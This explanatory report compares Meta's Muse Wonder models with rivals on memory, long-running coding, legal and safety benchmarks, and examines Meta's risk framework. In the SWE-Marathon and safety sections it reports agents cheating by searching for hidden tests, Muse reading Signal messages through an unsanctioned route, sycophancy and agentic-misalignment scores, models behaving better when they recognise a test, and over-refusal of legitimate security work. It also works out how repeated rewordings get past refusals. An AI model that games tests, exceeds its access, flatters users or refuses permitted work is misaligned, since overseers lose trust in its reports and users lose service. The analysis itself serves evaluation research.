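MemUse also compared seven memory setups. Accuracy on direct questions ranged from 19.7% to 70.1%, yet users were about equally satisfied with all seven. Forty people is a small group for comparing seven setups, so the study could have missed a modest effect on satisfaction. The gap between 78.8% and 7.9% is much too large to be explained by the small sample.

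### MemoryBench

Meta's evidence for Active Memory comes from a test called MemoryBench. Wonder scored 85.6 and Wonder Full 85.5, against 81.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.4 for GPT-6 Astra and 79.0 for Claude Fable 5.1. *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026), an article from The Stochastic Parrot, a news site run by AI models, points out that MemoryBench is Meta's internal test and that the model card doesn't give the number of items.

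That number determines how much a 4.1-point lead means. If the test has 100 independent pass-or-fail items, the standard error of the difference between Wonder and Opus 5.5 is about 5.2 points, so the lead could easily be luck. With 2,000 items, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, and the lead would be unlikely to be luck. In that case, Wonder would make about 22% fewer errors than Opus 5.5, a difference a regular user might notice.

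The tie between the two Wonder models is more surprising, since Wonder Full is the stronger one. Perhaps both learned to handle memory from the same training tasks, and Wonder Full's extra capability doesn't help. The remaining questions may also be ambiguous or wrongly marked, which would hold both models at the same level. Either way, a developer who wants Wonder for its memory loses nothing on this test without access to Wonder Full.

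The MemUse results suggest also checking whether a memory test uses direct questions about facts or leaves the model to notice that it needs a fact. Meta's definition of Active Memory is about noticing. Direct questions have become too easy to separate good models. The Stochastic Parrot gave a 24-item recall test to Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and all four got every item right. It couldn't include Wonder because its routing allows only services that retain no data and refused the call.

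Microsoft (2026) published an open alternative, STATE-Bench, in May. It supplies tasks, tools, a simulated user and scoring, and developers plug in their own memory systems. The benchmark measures whether memory makes an agent more reliable and helps it finish tasks in fewer turns. A STATE-Bench result for Wonder would be more useful than the MemoryBench score because other people could repeat it and it would measure the benefit to the user.

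In November Meta gave one figure for the Muse app itself, saying the upgraded models were 2.4 times less likely to forget key information needed to reach a goal, as 杨 reported. Without the starting rate, this could mean a fall from 24% of tasks to 10%, which would change how far people could rely on the app, or from 2.4% to 1%, which few would notice.

### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Meta's rivals had offered memory for a year or more before Wonder. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past chats as well as a list of saved facts the user can edit. Anthropic gave Claude a memory later that year and keeps a separate one for each project, so a fact from one setting is less likely to turn up in another. Gemini can also use past chats, and in January 2026 Google began letting it draw on Gmail, Photos and other Google apps if the user agrees. Muse's memory is closest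 to Gemini's, since both can learn about a person from accounts as well as from conversation.

These are all product features, whereas MemoryBench compares models. So Wonder's lead on the test doesn't mean that Muse remembers more about its users than ChatGPT does.

### What Active Focus adds

Meta had already claimed before October that Spark 1.3 asked questions and checked in. Wonder is supposed to do both better, but confirming any improvement would require comparing the two models.

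Trying another route and recovering from an error both start with a correct diagnosis. When a website rejects a form, the agent might be able to fix a wrongly formatted date, but not an expired policy. If it misreads the error message, it will either resubmit the same form or give up on a task it could have finished. Asking for clarification requires the model to separate what it can find out from what only the user can decide. Checking in requires it to predict which of its actions would be hard or impossible to undo.

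The product supplies much of the persistence by restarting the model after each tool result and saving the work if the connection drops. It also stops the run when the budget runs out. Muse Code goes further by keeping its specialized background agents active for the whole session, according to Agentpedia, so an agent that has already explored a project's tests doesn't have to start again for the next request. Many other coding tools start a helper for one narrow job and then discard what it learned. The drawback of keeping agents active is that their information about the code can go out of date while the main agent is editing it.

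Meta evaluates focus with a test called FocusBench, but in its launch post it doesn't describe the tasks or scoring, or say who built the test. Those details matter because Active Focus combines two opposing behaviors, persisting with a task and stopping to ask the user when necessary. If the score counts only finished tasks, an agent could do well by never asking the user anything. Testing both behaviors would require including some impossible or ambiguous tasks, where the right response is to stop and ask.

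The Rundown University tried a small exercise of this kind on launch day. It gave the standard Wonder model a workshop brief with an agenda and a budget, changed the attendance, and then added a requirement that made the original plan impossible. Wonder passed by explaining the conflict and asking what could change. This was a single run in one conversation, with no tools, so it shows that Wonder can ask at the right moment but not how often it does.

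In Meta's other figure from November, 杨 reported that Muse's completion rate rose by 67% on everyday tasks in which something unexpected happens. If this is a relative increase, the earlier models completed at most 60% of such tasks, because a 67% increase from any higher rate would exceed 100%.

### SWE-Marathon

Meta measures sustained work with a test that outsiders can inspect. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled 20 software projects and estimated that each would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. One project is to write a C compiler that matches an established compiler on 896 tests. Others are to translate the Kubernetes server software into another programming language and to build a working imitation of the chat program Slack that survives crashes.

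The agent gets a written goal, a starting environment and, for most tasks, some visible tests. It then works alone without knowing the time limit, which ranges from two to ten hours depending on the task. At the end, the project must pass a stricter set of hidden tests. For several of the imitated products, a second agent also operates the interface as a customer would, and the project must pass both checks.

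In June, Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on every task, for a total of 1,300 runs. No combination passed more than 30%. Wonder Full's 57.5% in October is a large advance on the best of those results, and Claude Opus 5.5 also scored well above them, at 46.3%.

The size of Wonder Full's lead over Opus 5.5 is less certain. Meta acknowledges in its model card that the models did not all use the same harness, and in the June runs, token use varied widely with the harness. GPT-5.5 typically used 0.4 million tokens per run in Terminus 2, a neutral open-source harness, and 4.8 million in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 used 4.4 million in Terminus 2 and 21.9 million in Claude Code. A harness that makes the same model use five or twelve times as many tokens could plausibly account for the eleven-point lead.

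Chance could also account for some of the eleven points. The two scores match 46 and 37 passes in 80 runs, which suggests that each model tried each of the 20 tasks four times. If so, the gap is nine runs. The simple formula that Desai and colleagues use for their error bars gives a standard error of nearly 8 points for the difference, so the lead is about 1.4 standard errors. The formula probably overstates the role of chance in these 20 tasks, since some are easy enough to pass every time and others are too hard to pass at all. But 20 tasks are a small sample of the software that people might want an agent to build. Wonder Full is more likely than not better at such work, but eleven points is not a reliable estimate of its lead.

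The failures in June are more informative about focus than the scores. Among 526 failed runs that the researchers could attribute to the agent, 42% ended with code that didn't work, 31% ran out of time and 8% stopped too early. In nearly all of them, the agent could have found the fault before submitting its work by testing it better. Some agents also got stuck in loops, and one made the same tool call 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, the pass rate was 41.9% in runs with the least repetition and 3.2% in those with the most. Recognizing that an approach has failed is therefore as much a part of focus as persistence.

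Long runs also depend on memory. The average run used 27.2 million tokens, counting everything the harness resent to the model, and many runs outgrew the context window. When that happens, Terminus 2 summarizes the earlier material. None of the 71 scored runs that needed a summary passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. Struggling agents take longer and so need summaries more often, which explains part of the difference. But an agent may well contradict an earlier design decision if the summary omits it.

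SWE-Marathon covers only half of Meta's definition of Active Focus. The agent has no user to consult during a run, so the test can't measure whether it asks good questions or checks in before important actions.

### A wedding seating chart

One of Meta's demonstrations is a wedding seating chart, which calls for both abilities. The details of the following case are invented.

A couple has 60 wedding guests and eight tables of eight. They ask their agent to finish the seating chart and send it to the caterer. They don't say who gets along, so the model first searches its stored memories. It finds that the groom's divorced parents want separate tables, the bride's grandmother uses a wheelchair and needs to sit near the door, and a friend named Priya is bringing her partner. The message about Priya's partner is from March, but in August she wrote that she would come alone. The product stored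 both messages with their dates, so the model uses the later one and plans for 59 guests.

Then the agent finds an email from the venue saying it can now fit only seven tables. That leaves 56 seats, three too few. The agent opens the venue's floor plan and finds that the tables can take nine. Three tables of nine and four of eight seat all 59 guests, and the grandmother's table can stay at eight to leave room for the wheelchair. A weak agent might instead report that the task is impossible or, worse, deliver a chart with three people missing.

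The venue also rents out small extra tables for $150. The agent can't tell from any document whether the couple would rather pay or squeeze in, so it asks them. They choose to squeeze in. The caterer will order food based on the chart, so the agent shows the couple the final version and waits for their approval before sending it. The caterer's copy lists tables and dietary needs but leaves out why the groom's parents are sitting apart.

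If the chart had put the parents together, the couple couldn't have told why. The product might never have stored the fact, the search might have missed it, or the model might have ignored it even though it was in the prompt. A developer can find out by reading the prompt. Better training would fix the problem only if the model had ignored the fact or worded the search query badly.

### Persistence and restraint

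Each question the agent skips saves the user time but adds risk. A simple rule is to ask when the chance of a mistake times its cost is greater than the cost of the interruption. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of misjudging what the couple wants, and a question takes a minute of their time, worth $1. If a mistake means reprinting $10 of place cards, the expected loss is 50 cents, so the agent should go ahead without asking. If it means a wrong $500 dinner order, the expected loss is $25, so the agent should ask.

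The rule depends on the model estimating its own chance of error, and a model that is too confident will ask too rarely.

Some tasks call for doing nothing for a long time. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, note how quickly agents have improved at working without a break. The evaluator METR measures the length of task that frontier models complete half the time, and it grew from four seconds in 2019 to more than sixteen hours in 2026. But an agent that is waiting for a price to drop or a reply to arrive should watch and act only when something changes. Current agents either "churn obsessively", as Microsoft puts it, or give up after a few attempts. (The name of the benchmark has nothing to do with Sentinel, the agent that checks Muse's actions.)

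Churning is expensive. If Wonder checked a web page every minute for eight hours, and each check added 2,000 tokens to the prompt, the input alone would cost about $50 even with caching. Checking once an hour would cost about 8 cents. The product can spend even less by running a small script that watches the page and calls the model only when the page changes. Meta's promise that Muse will keep working after the user closes the app depends on handling tasks like this well. A model that pushes harder to make progress could be worse at them.

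The conflict is more serious when the obstacle is deliberate. A login page, a missing permission and a site's ban on bots all block a task much as a software fault does, and training that rewards finished tasks encourages the model to get around any of them. In the SWE-Marathon runs, 13.8% of attempts included some move toward cheating, such as looking for the hidden tests or a stored solution. GPT-5.5 submitted work with a clear cheat in 26% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The benchmark's defenses caught all 132 of these submissions. Very capable models can therefore differ widely in how they treat a barrier, and a user can't tell from a high persistence score how a particular model will behave.

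In the Reuters tests, Muse read Signal messages without using Meta's own tool for connecting apps, which shows how taking another route can become a problem. Under Meta's definition, Wonder should work through blockers and check in before important actions, but the definition doesn't specify which instruction applies when the blocker is someone's refusal.

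## Meta's benchmark results against GPT-6 Astra, Claude and Gemini

In its launch results, Meta highlights memory, focus, coding and what it calls domain expertise, which includes law, finance and health. The results in the model card are more mixed than Meta's claim to lead on personal and professional agents suggests.

### Fourteen tests against Claude Opus 5.5

Meta's chart has fourteen rows, one for each test, and The Stochastic Parrot counted how each Wonder model did against Opus 5.5:

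| Model | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 5 | 9 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 8 | 6 |

Developers who pay for Wonder through the API get a model that trails Opus 5.5 on most of the tests Meta chose to publish. Wonder Full comes out slightly ahead, but eight wins out of fourteen is weak evidence that it is the better model. If each test were a coin toss between two equally good models, Wonder Full would still win eight or more about 40% of the time.

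A count like this also ignores the size of each win. These are three of Wonder Full's leads:

| Test | Wonder Full | Rival | Lead in points | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon (long software projects) | 57.5 | Opus 5.5, 46.3 | 11.2 | Meta, for its own model |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | 13.1 | GPT-6 Astra, 8.6 | 4.5 | Artificial Analysis |
| MemoryBench | 85.5 | Opus 5.5, 81.5 | 4.0 | Meta, on its internal test |

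### Where the numbers come from

Meta's comparison combines scores from several sources. The legal result came from Artificial Analysis, and some of the SWE-Marathon scores came from a public leaderboard. Meta ran its own models and, on some tests, its rivals' models too. It warned that its "best-effort" runs of the rival models may not have suited them.

The warning matters because small faults in a harness can lower a model's score by many points. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), an independent run of the legal test, lists several faults that the company fixed. The harness used to end a run if a model stopped without calling a "finish" tool, fail a run if the context window overflowed, and open images as unreadable binary text. These faults are unrelated to legal skill, but each could hurt one company's model much more than another's. Meta has had months to find such problems with its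 own models and has much less reason to look for them with Claude.

Wonder's losses are therefore more reliable evidence than its wins. If Opus 5.5 beat Wonder in Meta's setup, it would probably win by at least as much in one that Anthropic had tuned. A narrow win for Wonder could disappear in Anthropic's setup.

Meta could remove some of the doubt by publishing the number of questions in each test. Its July evaluation report on Muse Spark 1.1 included an appendix on sample sizes and confidence intervals, and another on configurations and harnesses. The Wonder model card doesn't even give the number of questions in MemoryBench.

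### The Personal Superintelligence Index

Meta also combines seven evaluations into its own score, the Personal Superintelligence Index. The index is weak evidence of how the models rank, because Meta also makes one of them. A composite can still be useful, since no single test covers everything a personal agent does, and averaging several reduces the effect of luck on any one of them.

The choice of tests alone can determine the winner. There are 3,432 ways to build an index from seven of the fourteen tests in Meta's chart. In eight of these, Wonder Full would beat Opus 5.5 on all seven tests, and in another eight it would lose six of the seven. This matters even if Meta picked its tests honestly, because a team building a personal agent will train for the abilities it considers important and then naturally include tests of the same abilities in its index.

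The ranking could also depend on how an index combines the scores, and there are two defensible methods. The first is a plain average. Wonder Full leads Opus 5.5 by 4.0 points on MemoryBench and by 11.2 on SWE-Marathon, so the coding test would contribute almost three times as much to the lead. The second measures how much lower a model's failure rate is, relative to its rival's. Wonder Full fails 14.5% of MemoryBench and Opus 5.5 fails 18.5%, so Wonder Full's rate is about 22% lower. On SWE-Marathon the rates are 42.5% and 53.7%, a difference of about 21%, so the two tests would count almost equally.

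The separate scores are more useful to a buyer than an index, which would mix them into one total. Someone who wants an agent to manage a calendar and remember a family's allergies can then ignore the coding result.

### What the Legal Agent Benchmark asks for

The best evidence about professional work comes from law, because two outside firms have tested the Wonder models on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). According to ClawdBytes (2026), a news digest, Harvey released LAB as an open-source test in May 2026 and chose to launch it without a leaderboard so that it could first agree on baseline results with other researchers.

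LAB gives an agent a folder of documents and requires a finished piece of work, while earlier legal benchmarks mostly gave a model a contract and a question about it. One task covers change-of-control clauses in contracts, which take effect when a company gets a new owner. Such a clause might let an important supplier end its contract after a takeover, so the buyer's lawyers have to find every one before the deal closes.

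The agent starts with instructions and the source documents. In Vals AI's version, it has six tools (for reading, editing, writing and finding files, searching text and running commands) and written guides to producing Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, but no internet access. It has to work out which documents matter, read them together and write a report for the team handling the deal. Harvey planted nine legal issues across the documents. An issue may be hard to find if, for example, a contract looks harmless but a later amendment gives the other side a right to terminate.

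According to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, a language model then grades the report pass or fail on each of 57 criteria, one at a time. The task counts as complete only if the report passes all 57, and a single failure reduces the score to zero. Harvey justifies this by arguing that a report identifying eight of ten risks is "not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete", because a missing risk could change the price of the deal or force the lawyers to redo the analysis.

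This rule makes small differences between models look large. If a model has a 96% chance of meeting each of 57 criteria, and the criteria are independent, it completes the task about 10% of the time. A model with a 94.8% chance completes it about 5% of the time. The first model would score twice as high as the second, although their reports were nearly the same.

The rule also magnifies errors by the grader. If the grader wrongly fails one good answer in 200, a perfect report on the change-of-control task would still fail about a quarter of the time. The rule magnifies faults in the test too. Harvey removed 17 criteria from LAB's private set of 120 tasks that no model could meet. If each criterion belonged to a different task, 14% of the tasks had been impossible to pass. Vals AI also found that the graders couldn't see tracked changes in Word files, so they couldn't properly judge whether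 an agent had marked up a contract as instructed. Vals AI fixed the problem, and Harvey adopted the fix.

Harvey's staff reported their first results on 26 May. Under the all-pass rule, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) found legal work "far from saturated" by frontier models. Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis's version of the test at launch, with 14.2%. Wonder Full scored 13.1% in October, but Artificial Analysis has revised the test since launch and warns against comparing the two sets of scores.

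### Vals AI's run

Vals AI tested 33 models on LAB's private tasks and published the results on 30 October. Developers can't train on those tasks directly, since Harvey doesn't publish them. These are the results for the models closest to Meta's claim:

| Model | Rank | Tasks passed | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 27.1% | $10.55 | 29 min |
| Muse Spark Open | 2 | 25.0% | $13.63 | 3 h 59 min |
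| Muse Wonder | 3 | 23.8% | $7.08 | 15 min |
| Muse Wonder Full | 4 | 23.3% | $5.41 | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 9.2% | $21.38 | 58 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 7.1% | $25.46 | 33 min |

Wonder's lead over Opus 5.5 is about three standard errors, too much to put down to luck. Bias by the graders is an unlikely explanation too. Vals AI used two, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and if they favored models from their own companies, Meta would have been at a disadvantage. Wonder was also much cheaper to run, at a third of the cost of Opus 5.5 per task. (Meta sells no API access to Wonder Full, so Vals AI presumably had a special arrangement, and a law firm can't count on paying $5.41.)

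But Gemini 4 Argon passed about four more of the 120 legal agent tasks than Wonder did. That gap is well within the range of chance, so the results suggest that Google and Meta are level on this test, with both far ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The two Wonder models are even closer to each other. Each score averages 240 verdicts, one from each of two graders on 120 tasks. Wonder's score corresponds to 57 passes and Wonder Full's to 56. As with MemoryBench, developers who can access only the standard model lose nothing here.

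Muse Spark Open's second place is harder to reconcile with Meta's view that larger base models account for Wonder's progress. The older model did as well as Wonder, so whatever makes Muse models good at LAB apparently predates those base models. Wonder was more efficient, using about half as many tokens as Spark Open and finishing in a sixteenth of the time, though the servers that ran each model may explain some of the time difference.

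All the leading models met most of the individual criteria: 96.3% for Argon, 96.1% for Wonder Full and 96.0% for Wonder. Results varied more by area of law. Wonder Full met 98.4% of the criteria in real estate, compared with Argon's 97.1%, but only 94.7% in corporate governance, where Argon met 97.9%. Vals AI lists ten areas, with an average of at most a dozen tasks in each, which is too few to justify choosing a model for a firm's property lawyers based on these differences.

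### Artificial Analysis's run

Wonder's lead is much smaller on the current Artificial Analysis leaderboard. At the max setting, Wonder passed 10.0% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 8.6%. Muse Spark 1.3 passed 8.9%.

All the scores on this leaderboard match whole numbers of passes out of 360, which suggests that each model tried the 120 private tasks three times. If so, Wonder passed 36 times and Astra 31, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Wonder Full's 13.1% at launch would be 47 passes, which would put it just under two standard errors ahead of Astra. The real uncertainty may be larger, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. Wonder Full is probably better than Astra on this version of the test, but this result is much less certain than Vals AI's.

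The two firms' results differ mostly for Meta's models. Astra passed 8.6% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's run and 7.1% in Vals AI's, while Wonder passed 10.0% and 23.8%. Vals AI warns that the two sets of results are not comparable because the harness and scoring differ. A likely cause of the disagreement is that Artificial Analysis also checks for invented facts, and a single one can fail a task that meets every criterion. In its run, Wonder apparently met 95.1% of the individual criteria and Astra 90.6%. Because a task must meet every criterion to pass, that difference should have put Wonder far ahead of Astra. A tendency to add unsupported details to otherwise thorough reports would explain why Wonder's lead was so small.

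If this is right, the two firms have measured different things, and the stricter version matters more to a lawyer. An associate can add a missing point to a draft, but an invented clause may go unnoticed until the other side's lawyers read it.

Newer models have also passed Wonder since October. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, from November, completed 11.1% of the tasks at $1.92 each, compared with $9.71 for Wonder. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed only 7.2%, at $39.84 each.

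### Does LAB measure legal skill?

Both rankings are strange. In Vals AI's run, a small Chinese model, MiMo V2.6 Flash, passed 13.3% of tasks at nine cents per task, while Opus 5.5 passed 9.2% at more than $21 per task. Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon scored almost ten points below Argon. It is hard to believe that Opus 5.5 is worse at legal work than twenty other models, some of them far weaker in general use.

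One possible explanation is that the grading favors long reports. A grader with a list of 57 points will reward a report that mentions everything, and has no reason to penalize one that buries the important risk on page 30. A model trained to write short, selective reports would then lose points for something many clients want. Another possible explanation is that some models were trained on similar tasks. Harvey published part of LAB in May, so any developer could have trained on the public tasks, or ones like them, before the autumn. This is legitimate and may make a model better at this kind of work. But it would make LAB a targeted task under Meta's own distinction, and a high score would then be weaker evidence of ability in other kinds of legal work.

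Lawyers could help test LAB's ranking by reading reports from Wonder, Argon and Opus 5.5 on the same tasks, without knowing which model wrote which, and choosing the one they would rather send to a client. If they preferred the reports that passed more criteria, the ranking would deserve more trust.

Meta's examples of domain expertise are also more everyday than a corporate takeover, and include understanding a lease and making sense of financial or health information. A tenant needs a plain-language explanation of the few clauses that matter, and needs to know when the answer depends on local law. LAB rewards completeness, so it tests this indirectly at best, and it doesn't test financial or health advice.

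### Coding

Wonder Full's lead over Opus 5.5 on SWE-Marathon is the largest of the three in points, but it's the hardest to interpret because the models ran in different harnesses and the test has only 20 projects.

An independent result points to a smaller advantage. Artificial Analysis tested coding agents with each model in its own company's tool. Wonder Full scored 68.4 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 68.0, according to Le Recul's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 contre Muse Wonder Full* (2026). Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-range model, below Opus, so an eleven-point lead for Wonder Full over Opus 5.5 on other coding tasks would be surprising, though possible.

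Speed might explain why the two results differ. Le Recul reports that Wonder Full took 29 minutes per task on average and Sonnet 5.5 took 87. SWE-Marathon has time limits, which caused many of the failures in June. An agent that works three times as fast can test and repair more of its code before the limit. If Opus 5.5 is about as slow as Sonnet, some of Wonder Full's lead may come from speed. That speed matters much more to a programmer waiting for the result than to one who leaves the agent running overnight.

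## Meta's safety assessment

Before releasing the Wonder models, Meta assessed whether they could contribute to a catastrophe in three areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI. Meta could not rule out that the models, without safeguards, had reached its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse. It rated the risk remaining after safeguards as "moderate or lower" in all three areas, according to *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026), an article based on the model card. Meta also called Wonder its "most aligned model to date" and promised a full safety report "soon".

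### What the risk levels mean

Meta made these judgments under its Superintelligence Scaling Framework, the successor to the framework it had applied to Muse Spark 1.0 and 1.1. The three areas and the labels "high" and "moderate or lower" are familiar from the older document, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which has these levels:

| Level before safeguards | What puts a model there | What Meta requires |
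|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It has relevant skills but could not substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario | Release is allowed |
| High | Its release could substantially contribute to such a scenario | Tighter protection of the weights, and release only with tested safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute, or release could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk | The same condition for release, and further development only if the risk is acceptable |

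The scenarios lead to eight outcomes. Three involve computer crime: much cheaper large-scale attacks, automated discovery of software flaws that would take experts a month or more to find, and mass fraud. Three involve weapons, from unskilled people obtaining known agents to experts developing new ones. In the last two, the developer loses the ability to evaluate a model before release or to monitor it afterward.

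Meta's safety assessment covers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible today without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreversible. Meta addresses slower or smaller harms elsewhere. A model rated "moderate or lower" can therefore still cause serious everyday harm, including privacy problems like those people reported with the Muse app.

Meta doesn't attach a number to "substantially contribute", so the risk level depends heavily on who assigns it. In the older framework, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk do so, and either can approve a release. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, also runs MSL, so the executive in charge of building the models can approve their release. An internal governance team reviews the process and the board oversees compliance, but neither is independent of the company. Even at the critical level, Meta promises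 to protect the weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

The older framework was only six months old when Wonder came out. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced it in April as a stricter version of an earlier policy, with a new section on loss of control and a commitment to publish safety reports. Frequent revision is reasonable in a fast-changing field, but it makes ratings harder to compare. If Meta moved a threshold between July and October, "high" would mean different things for Spark 1.1 and Wonder. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of new versions of its own policy so readers can see what changed.

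### Two ratings for one model

Meta first rates a model without safeguards, to find the most harm it could do. For Spark 1.1, the tests included a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse requests, since refusals would hide the model's knowledge. Meta then adds the safeguards, checks that they work and rates the risk that remains.

For the risk rating to stay at "moderate or lower" from one model to the next, safeguards have to improve as fast as the models do. Suppose a model without safeguards would give useful help with 80 of 100 dangerous requests, and the safeguards stop 95% of those answers, so four get through. If the next model's answers are twice as useful to an attacker, the safeguards must let only two through to keep the risk the same.

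"Could not rule out" means that the tests didn't clearly show the model to be below the threshold, so Meta treated it as if it were above. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* had already put the first Spark at the high level for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* kept the same levels for the mode that runs several subagents. In July, Meta retained the high rating for Spark 1.1 on two of the three weapons outcomes, but not on the development of new biological weapons. Spark 1.1 was noticeably better than its predecessor at using biological design software, with an average score of 55.2 against 39.2, though GPT-5.5 scored 67.4.

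The cybersecurity rating is more puzzling. In July, Meta also couldn't rule out the high level for Spark 1.1 in cybersecurity, even though the model scored well below its rivals on CyberGym, a test of work with real software flaws (59.0, against 81.8 for GPT-5.5 and 78.8 for Claude Opus 4.8). Wonder is a stronger coding model than Spark 1.1, yet Pogorelec mentions the high threshold only for chemical and biological misuse. The article may have left out the cyber finding. If Wonder did fall below the cyber threshold, the most likely reason is that Meta had changed the threshold or the tests, because Wonder is very unlikely to be worse at hacking than Spark 1.1.

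### The safeguards, and what they cost honest users

Meta uses several layers of safeguards. It filters the model's training data and trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. It also runs classifiers, separate programs that label a request or an answer as dangerous so that the system can block it. Automated systems monitor live traffic for problems that the tests missed.

Meta changed its training with the first Muse Spark. Earlier models learned what to do situation by situation, which was hard to scale. Meta rewrote its guidelines as testable principles and taught Spark the reasons behind them so that it could handle cases nobody had listed.

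For Wonder, Meta published a chart of results on a cyber misuse refusal benchmark. The July results for Spark 1.1 cover both kinds of error a safeguard can make, helping an attacker and turning away an honest user:

| Test | Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology requests refused | 97.7% | 69.2% | 94.9% | 57.7% |
| Chemical weapons requests refused | 99.8% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
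| Cyber misuse requests that succeeded | 2.8% | 39.1% | 42.5% | 31.6% |
| Catastrophic cyber misuse requests that succeeded | 3.9% | 18.1% | 20.1% | 3.1% |
| Legitimate cyber requests refused | 5.7% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.1% |

Spark 1.1 was much harder to misuse for hacking than its rivals, but it also refused more legitimate security work. At these rates, if 100 of 100,000 security questions were malicious, Spark 1.1 would stop 97 of them and GPT-5.5 would stop 61. Spark would also refuse about 5,700 legitimate questions, compared with about 1,300 for GPT-5.5. That is roughly 120 extra refusals for each additional malicious question stopped. The real number is probably lower, because test designers tend to choose legitimate questions that look suspicious. The refusals could still annoy the security professionals Meta hopes to attract, since it wants Wonder to help with defensive work such as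 finding flaws in code.

Meta's caution looked better on agent tasks. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, Spark 1.1 refused 16.5% of the harmless tasks, compared with 37.5% for Opus 4.8. Spark carried out 3.4% of the harmful tasks, and Opus carried out none.

Someone who keeps trying can get past safeguards even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If each rewording of a request had an independent 2.8% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 25 versions would have about an even chance of success. Meta therefore also looks for suspicious patterns in a user's activity over time and tries to deter people who persist.

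Classifiers and account monitoring don't protect a model that people run on their own machines, so the chemical and biological finding supports Wang's safety argument for keeping Wonder closed. It also raises a question about Muse Spark Open, which is very probably Spark 1.2. Spark 1.1 was already at the high level before safeguards, so Meta would have had to conclude, under either framework's logic, that its extra safety training made the open model safe enough to release, even if people retrained it to remove that training.

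### "Our most aligned model to date"

An aligned model does what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. In its claim, Meta compares Wonder only with its own earlier models, so Wonder could be the most aligned Muse model and still be less aligned than Claude or GPT.

The update from Spark 1.0 to 1.1 shows how much room there is between those two standards:

| Test | Better score | Spark 1.0 | Spark 1.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
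|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Misalignment (harmful choices by an agent) | Lower | 47.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| MASK (honesty under pressure) | Higher | 89.1 | 95.7 | 94.4 |
| Meta's sycophancy test (telling users what they want to hear) | Lower | 57.9 | 49.2 | 32.4 |

By these measures, Spark 1.1 was also Meta's most aligned model when it came out, but it was still much more sycophantic than Claude. It had almost no room left to improve on agentic misalignment. If Wonder scored 0.5 instead of 1.1 on that test, the claim would be true there, but the improvement would make little difference.

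At launch, Meta described Wonder's training in fairly general terms. It said it had taught the models to refuse requests for help with harmful acts and not to share private information without permission. Neither statement is direct evidence about sycophancy, honesty or how the models behave when their goals conflict with a user's, all of which Meta had measured for Spark 1.1.

Any such scores also depend on whether the model knew it was being tested. Apollo Research found that the first Spark often knew. By July, the score on a situational awareness test, which measures how well a model can work out its own circumstances, had risen from 29.3 to 55.1. In the same update, the agentic misalignment score fell by nearly 47 points. Better training may well explain most of that fall, but the score would also fall if the model had become better at recognizing tests.

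One of the loss-of-control scenarios in Meta's older framework is that a model's performance in tests consistently fails to predict its behavior after release. Meta could check whether this applies to Wonder by copying real tasks from its staff's use of the model, adding an opportunity to misbehave, and comparing the results with those from ordinary test scenarios. It could also report separate scores for the runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test.

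Wang takes loss of control seriously. In November he wrote that it was hard to imagine how people could control "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that keeps building better AI (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, Newsweek). He also rejected the idea that the industry should accept a "handover" of society to AI. His concern matches another scenario in the framework, in which new capabilities appear faster than a company can evaluate them. Meta's rating means it doesn't think Wonder is near that point. In July, Spark 1.1 scored 77.0 on AIRS-Bench, which tests AI research tasks, behind GPT-5.5 at 86.0. Wonder probably does better because it was trained on long software projects.

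### Private information and irreversible actions

Privacy training affects what the model reveals, but it doesn't stop an app from reading a notification or the screen, which was the subject of most complaints about Muse. A useful test would have to measure both how often the model discloses something it shouldn't and how often it withholds something it needs to share, because an agent that never reveals an address would pass the first part but couldn't complete an insurance claim.

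Meta acknowledges that the Wonder models can give inaccurate or biased answers, make mistakes in multi-step reasoning, and misjudge spatial relationships. Performance also varies with the language and how a developer sets up the model. Two of these weaknesses affect jobs Meta advertises, because long tasks involve many steps and an agent that plans a wedding may have to read a floor plan.

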